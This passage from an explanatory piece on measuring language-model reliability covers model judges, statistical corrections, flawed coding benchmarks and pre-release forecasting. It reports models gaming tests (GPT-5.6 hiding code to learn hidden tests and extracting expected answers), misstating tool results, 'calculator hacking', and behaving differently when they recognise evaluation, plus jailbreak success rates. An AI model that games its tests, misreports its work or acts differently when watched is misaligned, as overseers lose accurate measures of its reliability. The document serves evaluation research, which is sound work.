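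These two oracles could rank the same model very differently. Of the 14 model configurations that Ma and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash ranked last on the state check but fifth with the judge. The state check gives partial credit for a nearly correct result, while the judge fails a run that misses any of the five criteria.

Sometimes nobody knows the right output, but testers know how the outputs for two related inputs should be linked, which they call a metamorphic relation. For example, the sine of 1.2 must equal the sine of π − 1.2, whatever its value. Similarly, the deadline for disputing a charge should stay the same when only the customer's name changes, and an extra payment of £20 should lower the balance by £20.

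If the assistant gives two customers different deadlines for the same charge, at least one answer is wrong, even if the difference arose by chance. Testers need to repeat both prompts only if they want to know whether the customer's name caused the difference. If 3% of such pairs contradict each other, the average failure rate over the two kinds of prompt is at least 1.5%. The true rate may be much higher, because an assistant that gives everyone the same wrong deadline passes every one of these tests. Metamorphic testing therefore gives a lower bound on the failure rate, but a claim of reliability needs an upper bound.

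Human raters can judge things that no program can, but they also make mistakes. Zhao reports that participants in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of older model families overlooked some wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. Experts also disagree with each other. Ma and colleagues had three experts separately judge the same 100 agent runs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Given the pass rates in that sample, this means two experts agreed on about 89% of runs.

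### How often are model judges wrong?

A model judge reads an answer and a set of instructions and returns a verdict. Ma and colleagues chose Claude 4.5 Sonnet from three candidates because it agreed most closely with the experts and was least likely to pass a bad run. Its verdicts on the 100 runs compare with the experts' majority view as follows.

| | Judge fails the run | Judge passes the run |
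|---|---|---|
| Experts fail the run | 54 | 2 |
| Experts pass the run | 12 | 32 |

The judge agreed with the experts on 86 of the 100 runs, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another. Almost all of its mistakes were good runs that it rejected. It caught 96% of the failures but wrongly rejected 27% of the good runs, so it would report a failure rate of 66% when the experts found 56%. Ma and colleagues therefore present their success rates as lower bounds. Underestimating reliability is safer than overestimating it, but 100 runs are too few to measure either error rate precisely.

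They also had judges from two other model families score every run, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This makes favouritism towards Claude models less likely, but as Zhao warns, agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias that they share. If all three had learned the same false statement about a product, they would agree on the wrong verdict.

Researchers have found that model judges can be biased toward the answer they see first, the longer answer, or one they wrote themselves. They also agree less with people when judging which answer someone would like better. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same winner as a human user in 68.34% of 39,716 comparisons between chatbot answers, when guessing would have achieved 50%. Some of that disagreement must come from the people, whose preferences are inconsistent.

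### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can correct for it. Let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of failures that it flags, and let $f$ be its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable answers that it also flags. When the failure probability is $p$, the judge flags a proportion

$$q = p\,s + (1-p)\,f,$$

and solving for $p$ gives the corrected estimate

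$$\hat p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when a model is the judge.

Suppose the billing assistant fails seriously in 2% of conversations, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The judge will flag 2.78% of conversations, so the assistant will appear to exceed the company's 2.5% limit when it is actually within it. A laxer judge, with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, would flag only about 2% of the conversations of an assistant that fails in 3% of them, so that assistant would appear to meet the limit.

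The company has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from conversations that people have checked, which adds uncertainty. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that allows for this. If an assistant's failure rate were exactly at the 2.5% limit, the first judge would flag 3.2% of its conversations. The judge flagged 2.78% of this assistant's conversations, so the assistant would pass comfortably if the company knew the judge's error rates exactly and had 100,000 judged conversations. But if the company estimates the error rates from 1,000 checked conversations, of which only about 20 are failures, the test lowers the pass mark to about 2.6%, and the assistant fails. In the paper's simulations, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from a judge, every practical method did worse than one given the judge's true error rates.

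Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating the two error rates separately. People check a small random sample, and the judge scores both that sample and a much larger one. In the version that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \bar Y_{\text{small}} + \lambda\,(\hat q_{\text{large}} - \hat q_{\text{small}}).$$

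Here $\bar Y_{\text{small}}$ is the failure rate that people found, and the two $\hat q$ are the proportions that the judge flagged. The weight $\lambda$ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people find 20 failures in 1,000 conversations, and the judge flags 2.6% of those conversations and 2.78% of the 100,000. The small sample probably had a slightly lower failure rate than the large one, so with a weight of 0.64 the estimate rises from 2% to about 2.1%. The standard error falls from 0.44 percentage points to 0.29, as if people had checked about 2,300 conversations.

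For all of this to work, people must review a random sample of the same conversations that the judge scores. If they check only the conversations that customers complained about, the correction will be wrong. Most work on prediction-powered evaluation assumes independent or fixed sampling, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although newer methods relax this. The judge also has to stay the same, and the reviewers' labels have to be correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which tested partial auditing on multiple-choice questions, lists noisy human labels, changes in the mix of questions, and open-ended answers among the things it did not fully model, and all three are normal in a billing service.

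Testers can also go wrong by assuming that a judge's error rates on one model's answers apply to another's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large judged biology answers from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it scored 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B, which is too close to 0 to distinguish it from guessing.

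In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same judge error rates to correct both models' results led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. In a simulation where a weak judge was much more accurate on one model than on the other, this shared correction did more harm than using the raw verdicts. A company that replaces the model behind its assistant therefore has to check the judge again, even if the judge has not changed.

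### Rare failures among false alarms

The judge in the billing example scores 0.89 on Fiedler's measure, far better than either of these, but it is almost useless for measuring rare failures. Suppose the true failure probability is $10^{-4}$ and the judge grades a million outputs.

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failures | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 acceptable outputs | 9,999 | 989,901 |

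Fewer than one flag in 100 marks a real failure. The corrected estimate is exactly right if the testers know that the judge's false-positive rate is 1%. If they estimate that rate from 10,000 acceptable outputs that people have checked, its standard error is about 0.1 percentage points. An estimate of 0.9% would make the failure rate seem to be 0.12%, twelve times the true rate of 0.01%, and an estimate of 1.1% would make it seem negative. To reduce the standard error to half the failure rate, people would have to check about four million acceptable outputs. If they checked four million random outputs instead, they would find about 400 failures, enough to measure the failure rate to within about 10% without a judge.

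Even knowing the false-positive rate exactly would not be enough here, because the number of false flags in a million outputs varies by about 100 in either direction by chance alone, which is more than the 90 true flags.

Prediction-powered inference does not solve this problem. With these numbers, the best weight for the judge's verdicts is about 0.009. However many extra outputs the judge graded, its verdicts would improve the estimate less than collecting 1% more human labels would.

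The testers could instead have people review every flag. At five minutes each, the 10,089 flags would take about 840 hours, and the reviewers would find the 90 failures. The ten that the judge missed would remain among nearly 990,000 unflagged outputs. If people checked 10,000 of those at random and found no failures, the rule of three would still allow about 300 missed ones. Counting the 90 already found, the upper bound on the overall failure rate would be about 0.04%. Checking 20,000 random outputs instead would take the same effort and find about two failures, for an upper bound of about 0.03%. The judge is useful for debug testing here because it finds 90 failures that engineers can study, but it doesn't improve the bound.

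Testers could also plant known failures to see how many the judge catches, which would help if the planted failures resembled the real ones.

Human reviewers have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A reviewer who wrongly fails one good answer in 1,000 would report ten false failures for every real one at this failure rate, so someone else would need to confirm each report. The most effective remedy is an oracle with a far lower false-positive rate, usually one that looks for something narrow. A program that searches replies for other customers' account numbers might raise one false alarm in a million outputs, so nearly all of its flags would be real, but it would miss every other kind of failure.

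### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

Executable checks can also be wrong. The clearest recent evidence comes from coding, where people had assumed that marking was easy. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. A model is given a description of a problem and changes the code, and it passes if hidden tests then succeed. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024.

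OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, one problem's tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description did not give, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description did not ask for.

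OpenAI chose these 138 problems because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 problems behind that figure are 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the best model at the time failed only 19%, so bad marking may have accounted for much of the apparent room for improvement.

Some models passed flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description never clearly asked for, and in its reasoning the model recalled release notes that mentioned the parameter. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions, evidently because their training data included them. The faulty tests made this a bigger problem, because a model that remembered the original solution could pass where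 a skilled programmer who had never seen it would fail.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. If so, the problems the best model passed must include broken ones that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

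Besides tests that rejected good solutions, this audit found tests that checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. Human reviewers identified this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all the problems, while a review led by AI agents put it at 4.1%. In total, the human reviewers counted 249 broken problems and the agents counted 200. Both reviews covered only the 286 problems that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445. OpenAI is not a neutral auditor, since its own models compete on these benchmarks, but it published examples from the first audit in enough detail for others to check.

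### Is cheating a success?

An oracle can also work as designed and still leave the testers unsure what to count. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

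When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

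| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no results for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes pushed the estimate far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and other scores that OpenAI supplied.

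METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure suits a claim about reliability, because someone who asks for working software has not received it if the program merely passes the tests. But any cheating the testers miss counts as a success. METR also believes that the wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different wording might have given the same model a different time horizon.

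## Do the tests resemble real use?

Even with a perfect oracle, the measured failure rate can be wrong if the test conversations don't resemble real use. The failure probability depends on how often each demand $x$ occurs, given by the weight $P(x)$. Once a service is running, the company can get these weights right by sampling its traffic at random. Before release, testers have to predict what people will ask.

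### Building an operational profile

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, gave engineers a systematic way to predict how a system will be used. They start with the customers who will buy it and work down to its users, modes, functions, and individual operations, estimating at each level how often each item will occur. If 40% of the billing assistant's conversations come from small businesses, and 25% of those are about refunds, then small-business refunds make up 10% of the profile.

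Musa (1999) gives a later example, a telephone service that forwards a subscriber's calls. Its profile lists every operation with a probability, such as 0.18 for a voice call that the subscriber answers without needing a pager. Testers run the operations in these proportions, in random order. If a deadline cuts testing short, the operations that people use most will have had the most tests.

Testers can match tests to real use when software has a limited list of operations and some records of how people used earlier versions. A general-purpose language model has no such list. A programmer in Warsaw and a pupil doing homework in Manila give it different tasks in different languages, and a failure rate averaged over both may not be accurate for either. People also change how they use the model as they learn what it can do.

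Suppose a model handles two types of task, factual questions and coding. The old version fails on 1% of questions and 10% of coding tasks. The new version is better at both, failing on 0.8% and 8%.

| | Overall failure rate if 10% of tasks are coding | Overall failure rate if 30% are coding |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| New version | 1.5% | 3.0% |

Testers who assume that 10% of the tasks will be coding will forecast that the failure rate will fall from 1.9% to 1.5%. But if the better model attracts more programmers, and coding rises to 30% of the tasks, the failure rate will go up to 3.0%. More tests with the old mix would only make the wrong forecast more precise. Testers can guard against this error by reporting a failure rate for each type of task, so that users can apply their own mix, if they know it.

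### Replaying old conversations

Recent conversations are probably the most realistic guide to what users will ask of a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them to test a model before release. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and delete the rest of the conversation after each one. The candidate model then writes its own reply. Model judges grade the replies, and the share that shows a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same judges on real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecast.

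The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series and used about 1.3 million conversations, all from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones several weeks after release, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The published analysis uses the later forecasts, so knowledge of the results could not have shaped them, but they were not true pre-release predictions.

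In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7. Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely.

| Misbehaviour | Rate in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate in GPT-5.4 |
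|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and it predicted that the behaviour would become less common when it actually became more common.

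The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses this set in its release decisions, and testing with it is a form of debug testing. Across the three forecasts, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a category of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. The prompts on that subject had produced no failures in any of the models, so they could not predict a change. Over all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

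The simulation had more trouble beating the simple assumption that nothing will change. It came closer to GPT-5.4's actual rates than the old rates did in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on the average score that the team had chosen in advance. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be, and selecting them afterwards puts the no-change assumption at a disadvantage.

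To find the source of the errors, the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that the mix of requests was correct. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real service. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since addressed. They estimate that with a faithful simulation the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what people asked over a few months therefore had a limited effect on the forecasts' accuracy. The rates often changed more within a single release than from one release to the next, though OpenAI was also changing the model's standing instructions during that time.

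The same judges grade the simulated and the real replies, so their false alarms raise both rates. A forecast can therefore look accurate even when both rates are too high.

### What replay cannot show

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Three of the four releases had about 200,000 conversations each, so behaviour rarer than that would on average appear less than once in each. By the rule of three, finding no cases in a sample that size is still consistent with a rate as high as one in 67,000.

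A severe failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards (a form of importance sampling). This would not help with harms that arise only from a new ability, because people would not have asked the old model for something it could not do.

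Each simulation also ends after one reply, so it cannot show how users would respond. They may confide more after a more agreeable answer, or argue with a wrong one. The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old model. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those experiments don't show how people will behave after using the new model for a month.

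The samples left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, among others, so the forecasts apply only to the rest of ChatGPT's traffic. People who choose temporary chats may well ask about different things.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on the world outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, which are commands that read files, run programs or contact other services. Letting an unreleased model make these calls on live systems could cause the damage that testers want to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

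At first the simulated sessions were easy to spot. When a detector model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The detector now chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and served as the detector, so a stronger detector might still see a difference. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, but that test did not check whether the rates would also match for a new model.

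### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat, a public dataset that others can use instead. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free use of older OpenAI models. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of them with newer models and compared the rates of misalignment with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

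Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider who uses WildChat to estimate a failure rate of one in 10,000 should therefore allow for a true rate from about one in 900 to one in 110,000.

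The conversations are a poor match for current use. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. In the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Outsiders usually cannot read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it made forecasts of concealed uncertainty much worse.

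Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models appeared in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. The judge was an OpenAI model, and the researchers acknowledge that it may favour other OpenAI models. They are unsure whether the agreement means that ordinary chats can predict high-stakes behaviour or that Petri's scores mostly reflect ordinary faults.

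### When the model recognizes the test

Realistic test conversations also matter because a language model can often distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose that a model fails on 1% of demands when it classifies the conversation as a test and on 5% otherwise. If it correctly classifies 80% of test conversations and misclassifies 5% of real ones as tests, its measured failure rate will be 1.8% and its real one 4.8%. Running a million tests would only make the estimate of 1.8% more precise. The formulas for confidence bounds assume that the model is as likely to fail on a given demand in testing as in use, which is false here.

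Williams and colleagues measured how often this recognition could happen with GPT-5.2. They compared replayed and real conversations with six groups of standard evaluations on mathematics, coding, cheating and deception.

| Measure | Standard evaluations | Real conversations | Replayed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% | 5.12% |
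| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0% to 26.8% | 0.018% | 0.007% |
| The model's reasoning considers how someone will grade or oversee it | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% | 0.076% |

Alignment here means behaving as the developers intend. The separate copy relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The first row therefore shows that GPT-5.2 could recognize the tests when asked, but not that it did so while taking them.

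Recognizing a test, mentioning it and acting on it are different things, and *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also distinguishes between them. Counting only the mentions can make awareness seem to have fallen when it has risen. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

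Researchers would like to detect from a model's internal activity when it recognizes a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found patterns in six open models that distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance, although at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign of awareness. To check whether such patterns identify individual cases, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a "§" to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried for reading the model's internal activity reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

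### Which way does awareness push the results?

A model can look better than it is if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. The share hardly changed for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

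Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study from November that compared how six models behaved on a test of heeding warnings and in similar situations in real coding work. Every model did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered most. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warnings as a trick. The match between test and real cases was only approximate.

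*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of safety. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models followed rules more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. The gap ranged from about 5 to 50 points, depending on the model.

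Developers can try to measure the effect of a model's awareness of being tested by suppressing the internal patterns associated with it. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and saw modest increases in some misbehaviour, including cooperation with misuse, according to the company's report on the model, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. One explanation is that the model would help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Another is that checking whether a request is a test is part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would make the same check with real users.

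In its later report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse. Without that information, nobody can correct the failure rate. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

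Since the size and direction of the bias are unknown, making tests more realistic is safer than trying to correct the results. Replayed conversations were far more realistic than standard evaluations, but the figures in the table apply only to GPT-5.2. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that newer models detect artificial settings more easily, and that inconsistent tool responses can expose even a simulation built from real conversations.

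### Claims about deliberate misuse

Even a perfect replay of ordinary use would be little help in predicting attacks, because attackers adapt their requests to the system under test. If the developer repairs one weakness, attackers will look for another, so a profile of their requests from before the repair will be out of date.

Testers can still make a numerical claim if they count attackers or series of attempts instead of conversations. The claim has to specify the attackers' skill and resources, how long they may try, and what counts as success. Suppose a company hires 60 skilled people to try to get dangerous help from a model. Each works alone for ten hours, and none succeeds. By the rule of three, the company can say with 95% confidence that someone like them has less than a 5% chance of succeeding in ten hours. If 1,000 such people tried, up to 50 might succeed. The result sets no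 limit on how many might succeed in 100 hours.

The number of attempts matters just as much. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports the testing company Gray Swan's figures for the probability that disguised malicious instructions compromise a model across 15 attacks. They range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an Nvidia model. If 2.3% is the chance that at least one of the 15 attacks succeeds, and the attacks are independent and equally likely to work, each has about a 0.16% chance of success. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts would then have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures, so the true figure could be higher.

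Attackers also learn from one another. Once somebody publishes a method that works, people with no skill can copy it, and a success rate that was below 5% for experts may rise to nearly 100% for everyone. Testers' claims about misuse therefore hold only for the methods that attackers knew at the time.

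## Can failures too rare to observe be estimated?

When 60 hired attackers all fail to break a model, their success rate is probably below 5%, but it could be as low as zero. Any test in which the model never fails likewise gives only a probable upper limit on its failure rate. To measure the rate itself, testers have to see some failures, and seeing rare ones takes an enormous number of tests.

When a failure rate $p$ is small, the standard error of an estimate from $n$ independent tests is about $\sqrt{p/n}$. Suppose the true rate is $10^{-5}$ and testers want a standard error $\varepsilon$ of a tenth of that. As Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, they need

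$$n \approx \frac{p}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{10^{-5}}{(10^{-6})^2} = 10^7$$

tests. ("Five nines" is engineers' shorthand for 99.999% success.) About 100 of the ten million tests would fail. Testers need those 100 failures however rare the failure is, because a count of about 100 typically varies by about 10. At a rate of one in a billion, they would need 100 billion tests.

Researchers have tried to estimate the rates of rare failures with fewer tests by running failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, by breaking a rare failure into a series of more likely steps, and by extrapolating from cases in which the model nearly failed.

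### Testing failure-prone cases more often

Suppose one billing conversation in 1,000 includes a long chain of pasted emails. The assistant fails on 1% of these and never on anything else, so its failure probability is $10^{-5}$. Testers who suspect the emails can put them in half of the test conversations. This makes them 500 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. In 20,000 tests, about 10,000 conversations include emails and about 100 of those fail. Dividing 100 by 500 and then by 20,000 gives the correct rate, $10^{-5}$, with the same precision as ten million ordinary tests.

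Statisticians call this importance sampling. If $P(x)$ is how often case $x$ occurs in use and $Q(x)$ is how often the testers choose it, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \text{ drawn from } Q,$$

where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 if it does not. The estimate is correct on average if $Q(x)$ is above zero for every case that occurs in use and can fail. This is the support condition. Testers who ran only email conversations would break it, and would never learn about failures elsewhere.

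Even when the condition holds, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the assistant also fails on two in 100,000 of the ordinary conversations, so the true rate is $3 \times 10^{-5}$. There is an 82% chance that the 10,000 ordinary tests include none of these failures, and the testers will then report about $10^{-5}$ with a small standard error. If the tests include one, it counts double because ordinary conversations make up only half of the test, and the estimate jumps to about $11 \times 10^{-5}$. The estimate would be correct on average over many repetitions, but the testers run the test only once.

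### Learning where the failures are

Kim and colleagues found a way to choose $Q$ without guessing. They used nine templates for school arithmetic problems and produced about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers. They tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on low reasoning effort, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model attempted each problem several times, and it was counted as failing if its most common answer was wrong or there was a tie.

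On some templates, a single input value accounted for most of a model's failures. One template asks how many blue golf balls a juggler has, given the total number of balls, the fraction that are golf balls and the fraction of those that are blue. The blue fraction was 2/7 in 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on this template. In one example, the model had to find two-sevenths of 84 and answered 12 instead of 24. On a recipe template, 86% of Qwen's failures came when the recipe used one cup of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons needlessly. A single value also accounted for 81% of Gemini's failures on a third template. On some other templates, the failures were spread much more evenly.

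The researchers use the cross-entropy method to find such values automatically. They start by choosing every name and number with equal probability and run a batch of problems. They then work out how common each value is among the failures, after reweighting, and shift the sampling probabilities slightly towards those proportions. After ten rounds, the test consists largely of problems like the ones that failed. Finally, they mix in a share of the original distribution, between 10% and 50%, so that no value disappears from the test.

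In the best case, Gemini on one template, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. Among the other pairs of model and template, the largest reduction was about 17-fold, and many were between one- and fivefold. The 156-fold reduction also depended on taking the majority of 16 answers to each problem. With eight answers, the reduction for the same pair was about threefold, and with four there was almost none.

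Voting helps because it removes mistakes that happen by chance and leaves those that a particular input causes nearly every time. But chatbot users usually get one answer per question, so the failure rate they see would differ from that of a majority vote. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well on single answers. They also count each problem as one run, however many answers they collect for it, so 10,000 runs with 16 votes each would require 160,000 answers.

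The method can tell apart models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen on 0.061%. But these rates are well above one in 100,000, and the researchers left out the most reliable pairs because they had too few failures to study. The cross-entropy method needs failures to learn from, and at a rate of one in 100,000, ten rounds of 10,000 problems have a 37% chance of producing none.

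Arithmetic templates also avoid the hardest problem, knowing $P$. The researchers wrote the templates and decided that every combination was equally likely, so they could calculate each weight exactly. But nobody knows how likely a customer is to send a particular message. The billing company could instead sort a large sample of its traffic into broad types of conversation and use the frequency of each type as its weight. Any sorting errors would carry over into the result.

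### Making a model misbehave on purpose

The weights can be exact when the prompt is fixed and only the answer varies. A language model gives a probability to every token it writes, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely the model was to produce a given answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this calculation in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how likely prompts are to elicit harmful answers.

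They first showed why a few answers per prompt are not enough. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks or disguises, and a judge model marked the answers. The table compares one answer made of the model's most likely tokens with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
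|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

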